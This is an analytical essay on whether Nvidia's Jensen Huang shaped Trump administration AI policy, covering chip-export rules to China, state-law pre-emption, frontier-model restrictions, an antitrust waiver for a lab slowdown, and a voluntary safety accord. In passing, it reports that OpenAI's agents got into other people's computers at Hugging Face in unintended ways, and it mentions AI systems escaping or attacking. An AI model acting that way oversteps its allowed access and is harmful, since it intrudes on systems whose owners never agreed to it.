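Congress has been much less receptive to Huang than the White House has. In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, promoted the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Huang said the act would do America even more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final bill in December 2025.

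The White House supported Nvidia's campaign against the measure, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). At the 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, and accused him of now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment. Lobbying is a more ordinary kind of influence than a friend's late-night telephone calls, and the effects of the two are hard to separate when the president's staff and the lobbyists want the same thing.

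The victory may last only a year. By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to put three tougher measures into the next defence bill, and Beijing was objecting, as Chow (2026) describes in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. They are:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely.
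- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching rules.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December, the day Huang testified before him (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. In early December, the bill still had to pass both chambers and reach the president.

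Huang's reinstatement, which Trump helped to bring about, seems to have strengthened the bills' supporters. Several lawmakers responded by urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Warren, who is expected to chair the Banking Committee when Democrats take control of Congress in January, said Huang's return made export legislation more urgent. Huang's closeness to Trump may therefore be reducing support for Nvidia in Congress, although many of these lawmakers had wanted tighter controls long before.

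### The rules in December 2026

The administration has also tightened its own rules. Until November, a Chinese company that could not import a Blackwell chip could often rent time on one in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless they belong to an American company.

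The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News, though Kress said orders from other customers would make up for it. At last quarter's pace, H200 sales to China would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. On these figures, the administration has taken several times as much business from Nvidia as it gave the company by approving the H200.

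Officials had probably started writing the rule while Huang was still in charge, since a rule this complicated usually takes more than a few days to write. Its release within a week of his resignation is therefore weak evidence that his absence left Nvidia without protection. His return did not reverse the trend either. On the day he was reinstated, Washington put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba on its trade blacklist (*Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026)).

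The official announcement of the rule points to a dispute within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau normally writes export rules itself. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the blacklisting.

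Congress wants to know whether Huang's connections contributed to that delay. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. So far the public evidence shows slow enforcement that suited Nvidia's business, but it doesn't show that Huang asked officials to go slowly.

As of early December 2026, Nvidia can apply to sell the H200 and older chips to China but has stopped shipping them. It cannot sell Blackwell chips there, and Congress may soon write that ban into law. Chinese companies can no longer count on renting large numbers of the best American chips abroad.

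### Would sales keep China dependent on Nvidia?

Huang argues for selling to China first on the basis of software. He says programmers write for whatever chips they can get, and a country full of programmers who use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, will keep buying Nvidia's products. He told the CSIS audience that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they can't buy American chips, he argued, they will build their own complete system around Huawei's chips and export it, as Huawei did with 5G mobile networks. He made the same point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market.

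Huang's best evidence is the growth of China's chip industry under the controls. He said at CSIS that it was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent. At those rates, an industry one-tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years. Doubling is easier for a small industry than for a large one, so the gap would probably take longer to close. But Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate it.

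Beijing's response to the H200 seriously weakens this argument. Chinese companies can become dependent on American chips only if their government lets them, and it refused most deliveries even after Washington approved them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Huang could answer that China learned from the American bans not to rely on Nvidia. The bans probably did make China more determined to produce its own chips, but in 2015, years before the controls, it had already set a goal of making most of them itself.

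Opponents of the sales argue that training a leading model takes enormous computing power, that Chinese factories can't yet make enough good chips, and that every H200 Nvidia sends helps to fill the gap. Their best evidence is a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese developers' behaviour since then also supports this, if they are indeed renting or smuggling Blackwell chips when they could buy Huawei's at home.

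There is less evidence on military use. Reuters reported in January 2024, citing public tender documents, that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes had bought small batches of Nvidia chips that US rules restricted. Huang has said that China's armed forces won't rely on American technology because Washington could cut it off at any time, but the tenders show that some military bodies were willing to buy it. They don't show how much the chips improved any weapon, and a chip in a civilian data centre can also do military work without leaving a public record.

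Both sides could be right about different periods. Selling chips to China would strengthen its AI developers within months, while refusing would strengthen its chipmakers over many years. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should therefore worry more about the developers, and someone who expects a long commercial contest should worry more about the chipmakers. Huang's support for exports fits his belief that no decisive or catastrophic AI is close. Opponents of sales have the better evidence about the short term, because China clearly wants American chips and Beijing can prevent the dependence on them that Huang wants to create.

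At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego pointed out that spies also influence their targets, and that Huang had been seeing the businesswoman while lobbying Congress. Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a Chinese agent (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain his position on exports.

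### Chinese open-weight models

China's open-weight models have also divided Washington. The administration was deciding what to do about them in July 2026, when Huang told Axios that officials should not restrict AI because of "science fiction". He didn't mention Chinese models in the remarks Axios published, but he had defended open models at CSIS, saying that start-ups, universities and scientists depend on them and that China was "way ahead".

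The officials' main complaint was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It lets a developer gain some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for the research behind them. In the week of Huang's interview, Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that did this on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi model, and said the company had probably trained its models on Nvidia chips.

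The pressure grew in the autumn. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

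These recommendations are not binding, and they fall well short of banning private companies from downloading Chinese models. The chairmen also want the US to develop its own open models, which would suit Nvidia. But the administration treated the Chinese developers as a threat within days of hearing Huang warn against overreaction.

### What Huang asked for and what he got

In the table, "granted" means that the government did what Huang or Nvidia wanted, whether or not he was the reason.

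| Request | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Drop the AI Diffusion Rule | Granted: the administration declined to enforce it in May 2025 and repealed most of it in November 2026 |
| Allow H20 sales to China | Granted in July 2025, then made conditional on a 15 per cent share for the government |
| Keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill | Granted in December 2025, but stricter bills are close to passing |
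| Let Nvidia compete freely in China | Partly granted: H200 and older chips only, with licences and a 25 per cent charge |
| Avoid restrictions on AI based on "science fiction", including on open models | Partly granted: no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, but threats of sanctions against their developers |
| Allow Blackwell sales to China | Refused |

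## Has Washington resisted slowing AI, and did Huang have a part in it?

Hinton was worried about policy towards American labs, and there the Trump administration has mostly taken the same side as Huang, with a notable exception in June 2026.

A government can refuse to slow AI, to regulate it or to discuss its risks, and these refusals are easy to confuse. A law that makes companies report accidents regulates AI without delaying it. The White House can also delay AI without a new law by asking a lab to hold back a model, and two presidents can discuss the risks without agreeing to act. Hinton's remark about Huang concerned slowing AI, although Hinton also wants regulation in the form of mandatory testing.

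### The rules Trump withdrew in 2025

Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, as the Republican election platform had promised the previous July. Three days later he signed his own order, with "Removing Barriers" in its title. It required officials to undo any other actions under Biden's order that held AI back, and to write an action plan within 180 days. Trump and Huang first met on 31 January, after both decisions.

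Revoking Biden's order probably didn't speed up the labs, because the order had given officials no power to stop a training run. The government mainly lost information about large runs and safety tests, which it would need if it ever wanted to slow the labs down.

Huang seems to have given Trump the kind of advice that Hinton fears. In *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026), people familiar with the January meeting say that Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, urged the president to remove the obstacles to faster development so that America could win the race with China. Chinese companies had just released models that were cheaper than American ones and about as powerful. But the account comes from unnamed people almost two years later, and Trump had signed his order on removing barriers eight days before the meeting, so Huang was encouraging him to continue.

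In July 2025 the administration published its action plan of more than 90 measures. It promised faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models and help for companies selling American chips, models and software abroad as a package. Huang had argued for much of this. But the administration also told officials to explore location checks to keep advanced chips out of hostile countries, and Nvidia publicly opposed mandatory tracking the following month.

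The plan called for tests of whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. These measures would not slow the labs, but they suggest that the administration was willing to discuss AI's risks.

### State laws

With no federal AI law, several states wrote their own, and the administration tried to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that attacked the state laws in other ways:

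- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge them in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband money.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a federal law to override state rules, though not those on child safety.

The timing suggests that Huang influenced the order. On 3 December, the day he met Trump in Washington, he told reporters that state-by-state regulation "would drag this industry into a halt" and endanger national security. He thought a federal rule would be wisest. Trump signed the order eight days later.

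But journalists had already published a draft of the order in November, and Trump had called for a single federal standard in his July speech. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several large investors wanted one too, and Sacks led the work on the order inside the White House. Huang joined the campaign publicly when it was nearly over. He may have strengthened Trump's resolve, but Trump would very probably have issued the order without him.

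Huang's claim about the effect of state laws now looks wrong. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and over the following months the labs released models quickly and Nvidia's revenue doubled. Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents takes some staff time but doesn't delay a training run. Trump's order against state laws is therefore better evidence that he resists regulation than that he resists slowing AI.

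### The restrictions of June 2026

The administration did hold back frontier models once, when it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and pressed for limits on OpenAI's latest model. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes an abrupt policy change that met swift opposition. The government also proposed a system for vetting new models. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that technology companies had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and that some now longed for Biden-style regulation. Companies can plan for a written reporting duty more easily than for a sudden restriction.

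This episode is the best counterexample to Hinton's warning. Huang had been friendly with Trump for more than a year by then, and the government still interfered with the release of leading models. Axios observed in July that the administration was promoting rapid adoption of AI while treating some of the most advanced systems as national security threats. The administration evidently accepted that some models were dangerous, even if it didn't share Hinton's reasons for thinking so.

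The restrictions seem to have ended by 6 July, more than two weeks before Huang publicly said he feared the administration would overcorrect. In early August the government introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models. Its terms were unclear and industry observers doubted its force, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). A voluntary review suited Huang much better than compulsory vetting, and he may have argued for it privately. But most of the industry wanted the same thing, and there is no direct evidence that he had a part in the decision.

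### The labs ask for an antitrust waiver

The labs' requests in September for help slowing down were unusual because they came from the companies that would have to slow down. In July, more than 1,100 lab employees had already signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its internal work. He also wanted Washington to let rival labs discuss certain safety matters together (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*; Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

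The legal obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. A lab may postpone a model on its own, but if several labs agree to do so, a court may treat them like manufacturers who agree to limit production. Good intentions are a poor defence, as a society of engineers found in 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled against its ban on competitive bidding. The society had defended the ban on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that such arguments amounted to an attack on competition itself, which the law doesn't allow. A waiver would let the labs discuss specified subjects without this risk.

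Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The Associated Press reported that they subscribe to the companies' chatbots and allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and say the companies made their agreement "in public". Stan notes that the complaint has no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

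The plaintiffs use the companies' caution as evidence against them. They argue that Amodei showed he knew the legal risk by asking for a waiver, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without one. The defendants could answer that executives can publicly agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on what each will do about it. But the plaintiffs also point out that no waiver exists and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. Washington could have weakened that part of the case by granting a waiver or ordering a slowdown. Its inaction therefore discourages a voluntary slowdown, though it doesn't prohibit one.

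### How the White House answered

On 10 September, before Amodei published, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as he left Dallas and talked about America's lead over China, Stanciuc reports. Three days later, at his golf resort in Ireland, he conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen. On 14 September he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He made his on-stage call to Huang the same day.

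The administration called the waiver request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business jargon, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out. Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one. Either the companies privately wanted more than the essay asked for, or the administration rejected a broader request than Amodei's.

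Huang had made much the same charge in July, when he accused some AI companies of seeking regulations to their advantage. But Sacks had made it earlier, in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win favourable rules. There were also legal reasons to say no. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

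Some journalists treat Huang's influence on Trump's answer as established. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) describes Trump as increasingly echoing Huang. It quotes Samuel Hammond, an AI policy specialist at the Foundation for American Innovation, who said that Trump loves winners and that Huang is "really good at speaking his language". That would help any adviser, but Hammond does not name a decision that Huang changed. The order of their public statements does not support the claim either, since Trump dismissed the danger in Dallas a week before Huang said in Scotland, around 17 September, that the recent AI incidents had done no harm.

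### The accord of 29 September

At the end of the month Trump invited the technology executives to lunch at the White House. That day he promised to "never stifle" AI's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk, who had endorsed the slowdown, on his left. Amodei, Vance, Bessent and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, were also there.

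Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to Kumar (2026) in *Trump’s AI summit*, the companies promised to put safeguards in place so that their systems work as intended, to find and fix problems, and to have independent auditors check whether the safeguards are effective. They also promised to stop their systems from getting into other people's computers in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face that July.

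Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Unlike a constitution, the accord has no courts to enforce it. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, and proposed a ten-member board to oversee safety but named no members. Biden had likewise begun with voluntary promises, which Nvidia joined in September 2023, but he issued his executive order a month later.

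None of the reported commitments concerns the pace of development, so the accord gave Amodei the outside checks he wanted but not the coordinated slowdown. Huang got nearly everything he had asked for. He had backed outside auditors on Ezra Klein's podcast six days earlier and preferred existing laws to new ones. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) describes Trump as "advised by" Huang and Sacks. This is consistent with Huang having influenced the accord, but almost everyone involved favored audits, and no published account identifies who drafted the text.

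Trump's policy also let each lab slow down on its own. The day before the lunch, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Altman said on CNBC that the company was pacing its progress and that this sometimes meant not training a model.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Kumar notes that the order also requires the administration to propose a legal definition of the term. A definition could help anyone who later wants to regulate such systems, though Trump said he changed the name because the technology is "not artificial".

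### Congress and Hinton's briefing

Coxon's resignation alarmed many members of Congress, and one House Democrat wanted to "act with urgency", as Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who wants to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, quickly arranged a private briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for senators of both parties, according to Axios. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists three speakers:

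- Hinton.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk.
- Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident.

The briefing took place at the Capitol on 16 September, six days before NDTV published Hinton's remark about Huang. As he left, Hinton warned that perhaps one year remained to set limits, according to the Greek report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026). NewsTomato reports his warning as being that Congress might lose control if it did not establish safeguards within a year. The White House gave no known reply to the briefing. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had asked for a separate, classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to chips and AI cyberattacks. He accused the administration of "looking the other way".

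Congress was not ready to act in September, or even within a year. The House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign for the midterms, and eNCA describes divisions within both parties. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Johnson opposed emergency action because he thought it would make the US lose the race with China. He had suggested to Trump that Congress meet with the leading executives instead, so the idea for the September lunch may have come partly from him.

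Senators from both parties were drafting a requirement that companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them. One House bill would set national rules for advanced models, and another would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. According to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, OpenAI was the lab most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

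Anthropic, meanwhile, was circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Such a risk may be hard to prove before anything has gone wrong, particularly when the company holds most of the evidence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

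So a lab that wanted a slowdown supported pre-emption, as did Huang and Trump. The safety advocates' complaint also makes it harder to separate cautious labs from a reckless chip seller. Anthropic was asking for a power to stop dangerous models, but officials could rarely have used it.

The White House answered Congress mainly by offering self-regulation. But the September accord left room for future federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Senators criticised Nvidia in December for its lobbying, but that lobbying concerned chip exports and is not evidence that Huang worked against these safety bills.

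Huang would have a strong interest in the shutdown bill if it covered open-weight models, which developers can't recall. Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026) quotes people familiar with the matter as saying that Trump and Vance intervened in his reinstatement because they were convinced that he alone protected American open-weight models. Unlike most accounts of the friendship, this one connects their loyalty to Huang with an AI policy. However, the administration had supported open models since its 2025 plan, so it may have valued him for advancing a policy it already had.

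### Talks with China

On the day NDTV published Hinton's interview, The New Indian Express reported that Trump had rejected international regulation of AI. He told reporters that the United States "rejects" any global attempt at it, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Yet that same week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), to hold regular talks.

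Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", and Voice of America covered a further claim by Bessent in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Some of these commitments were recorded much more firmly than others.

| Commitment | Who announced it | In what form |
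|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | The United States, September | Announcement after the summit |
| Some "joint guardrails" | Trump, November | A remark without details |
| AI "always under human control" | China, November | China's account of the talks |
| Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent, November | A remark; no written statement released after the talks includes it |

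Biden and Xi had reached a firmer understanding on a narrower subject in November 2024. The White House's written summary of their meeting recorded that both leaders wanted humans to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. When nothing is written down, officials on both sides can later dispute or quietly forget what their leaders promised.

Even so, the talks are evidence against the broadest reading of Hinton's warning. Trump publicly called the danger a hoax, but he still authorised officials to discuss it with America's main rival, and he accepted in November that some limits were necessary. Huang has no known part in the talks. If Huang was telling Trump that the risks were imaginary, Trump did not follow the advice consistently.

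The talks are much weaker evidence that Washington might slow AI. In September, Trump said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", as Rugaber and colleagues report. Whoever leads a race has the most to lose from a pause, unless they think the race itself is dangerous. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an AI system escapes or attacks something, but it would not require either country to delay a training run.

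## Does access explain Trump's policy, or would it have been the same anyway?

Huang has urged Washington not to hold AI back, and Trump mostly hasn't. Huang influenced that policy only if Trump would have decided differently without him, which can't be tested directly. We can still look for signs that Huang's advice changed particular decisions, and consider how much of Trump's policy other explanations account for.

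### How access can change a decision

*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, treats access as a step towards more important actions by officials, such as drafting bills. Legislators have little time, so they favour people who can offer campaign support or useful information. Someone who has a president's attention can use it in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

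Huang might influence Trump by telling him something he didn't know. Trump would then start using a new fact or argument, which would be stronger evidence of Huang's influence if few other people could have given it to him. On CNBC in November, for example, Trump said there was not much of a market for the older chips that Nvidia may sell to China (*Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*). He must have got this from someone, and it suits Nvidia because it makes the concession sound small. But Sacks or Lutnick could have told him the same thing.

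Huang could also set the agenda by raising a subject Trump would have ignored or framing it to favour one answer. A president who asks how to beat China at AI will get different options from one who asks how to keep AI under control. Evidence of this influence would be a new subject in Trump's plans soon after he spoke with Huang. Blackwell may be an example, since Trump expected to discuss that particular chip with Xi in October 2025.

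Reassurance is the hardest kind of influence to detect, because the president ends up with the policy he already favored. The only evidence would be a doubt that disappears after a conversation. Trump was briefly open to guardrails in September 2026, but no longer was by the day he phoned Huang on stage. If he dismissed them before the call, the call can't explain the change, and in either case he was returning to his earlier view.

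An executive can also offer something in return for favourable policy. If that worked, we would expect favours soon after gifts or promises, and better treatment for supporters than for opponents. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States with its partners. A day later it disclosed the new restrictions on its H20 chip, so the promise brought no immediate relief.

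Finally, Huang could crowd out other advisers by taking up the president's time. Officials would then complain that they had learned of decisions too late to object. There is some evidence against this. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told The New York Times he had checked with the attorney general, Todd Blanche, and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, before recommending Huang's return. Amodei and Musk, who both favoured a slowdown, also attended the same White House lunch as Huang that September.

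### What experiments on donors found

It is hard to tell whether Huang's access changed Trump's policy, because Trump may have already agreed with him. Political scientists face the same problem when they study donors. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so when a donor gets a meeting and then a favourable vote, the donation may have caused neither.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet some of its supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar members. In each group, one office chosen at random received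 an email describing the visitors as donors, and the other two received an almost identical email describing them as constituents.

Offices that knew about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for the others. For meetings with any senior official, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. Differences this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But the first comparison is between about eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The donors were no more likely to get a meeting of some kind, but the people they met were more senior.

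The experiment shows that money can buy access, but it couldn't show whether access changes policy. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. However, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez) tested how local governments in five states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors had better access.

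### From Congress to the White House

These findings apply only partly to Trump. CREDO's supporters were strangers asking for a half-hour meeting, whereas Trump phones Huang himself. The congressional experiment couldn't measure what happens after someone gains access, which is what matters in Huang's case.

If Huang does persuade Trump, though, the effect is much larger than if he persuaded one of 435 representatives. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate America Retools Lobbying Strategies in Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that Trump increasingly makes the executive branch's decisions himself and that fewer people have real influence. Campaign money should matter less to him than to a representative, because the Constitution bars him from winning another term, but he still raises money for projects such as the White House ballroom.

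Some direct evidence on presidents comes from two finance professors, Brown and Jiekun Huang, who used visitor logs to identify 2,401 meetings between corporate executives and officials at Barack Obama's White House from 2009 to 2015. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the companies' shares rose by 0.38 per cent more than expected. The gain was 0.51 per cent for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 per cent for the rest. For a company of Nvidia's size, 0.38 per cent would be about $15 billion.

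Executives may time their visits for when good news is already on the way, so the professors also looked at Trump's election in 2016, which made access to Obama's officials worthless. Over the next three days, shares in companies with that access did about 0.7 per cent worse than those of similar companies, although companies close to Obama may also have had more to lose from Trump's policies. Companies with access had received more government contracts and more favourable regulatory decisions after their meetings. This is good evidence that access is valuable on average, but it can't show which decisions any one executive changed.

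Nobody could repeat the study for Trump's first term, because he closed the visitor logs in April 2017, as Financial Advisor reported. Other evidence from that term comes from Fotak, Lee and colleagues, who examined in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* which companies escaped the tariffs on Chinese goods that began in 2018. Past donations to the president's party raised a company's chances of an exemption, and donations to the opposition lowered them. The researchers concluded that officials were exchanging favours rather than acting on useful information from companies, because donating to the other party doesn't make a company's information less useful.

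In Trump's second term, Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Van Hollen have similarly complained that an opaque process for tariff exemptions benefits companies in favour with the White House, according to Connecticut Public (2026). They named no companies but pointed to the exemption for smartphones, which Apple sells. Nvidia's gifts to Trump's causes fit this pattern, but so do those of other technology companies.

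### How AI companies persuade officials

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews about how the AI industry influences policy. The interviewees were specialists from government, universities and think tanks, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting was the most common answer, coming up in 15 interviews. Direct lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, control of information in nine, and the status of executives and engineers in seven. Only four mentioned donations and gifts as important.

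Some of the methods interviewees described sound a lot like Huang's. They said companies tell officials that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, and that executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that people who build AI know there is nothing to fear. One interviewee thought politicians echo executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". That would explain why Trump might listen to Huang over Hinton, who is 78 and no longer builds AI.

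But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The counts measure how many specialists thought a method was important, not how often it worked. Most interviewees also did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so showing capture here would require proof both that Huang changed Trump's mind and that his advice was bad for the public.

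In a newer, less cautious study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they consider capture. They found that the industry's most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest requires restraint. Huang has used all three, but many politicians who never met him have too, so the arguments are poor evidence of where Trump got his views.

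### Why Trump might have needed no persuading

Trump disliked regulation long before he befriended Huang. In January 2017 he ordered agencies to find two rules to repeal for each new one. In 2020 his budget office told agencies to avoid measures that would needlessly hamper AI. While campaigning in September 2024, he promised to repeal ten rules for each new one. That dislike explains his hostility to AI laws well, but it doesn't explain why his government restricted Claude Fable 5.

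Trump's rivalry with China also dates from his first term, when he imposed the tariffs and put Huawei on a trade blacklist. If he believes that whoever leads in AI will dominate, he has a reason to reject any slowdown that China doesn't share. He would also have a reason to keep good chips out of China, where Huang wants to sell them.

Trump's third motive is the economy. Spiering reports that during Huang's Senate hearing in December 2026, Trump posted that he didn't want to preside over a "Financial Collapse" like Herbert Hoover, the president when the Great Depression began. Two days earlier, Trump had said that supporting Huang's return prevented a market collapse (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). That claim can't be checked, but Nvidia's market value rose by $1 trillion on news of Huang's return (CBS News, 2026,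 *Trump, tech leaders and investors cheer Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia*).

Trump has changed policy in response to the markets before. In April 2025 he paused most of his new tariffs after a week of falling prices, saying that people were getting "yippy". The economy has also come to depend on AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, though that figure overstates its contribution because the United States imports much of the equipment.

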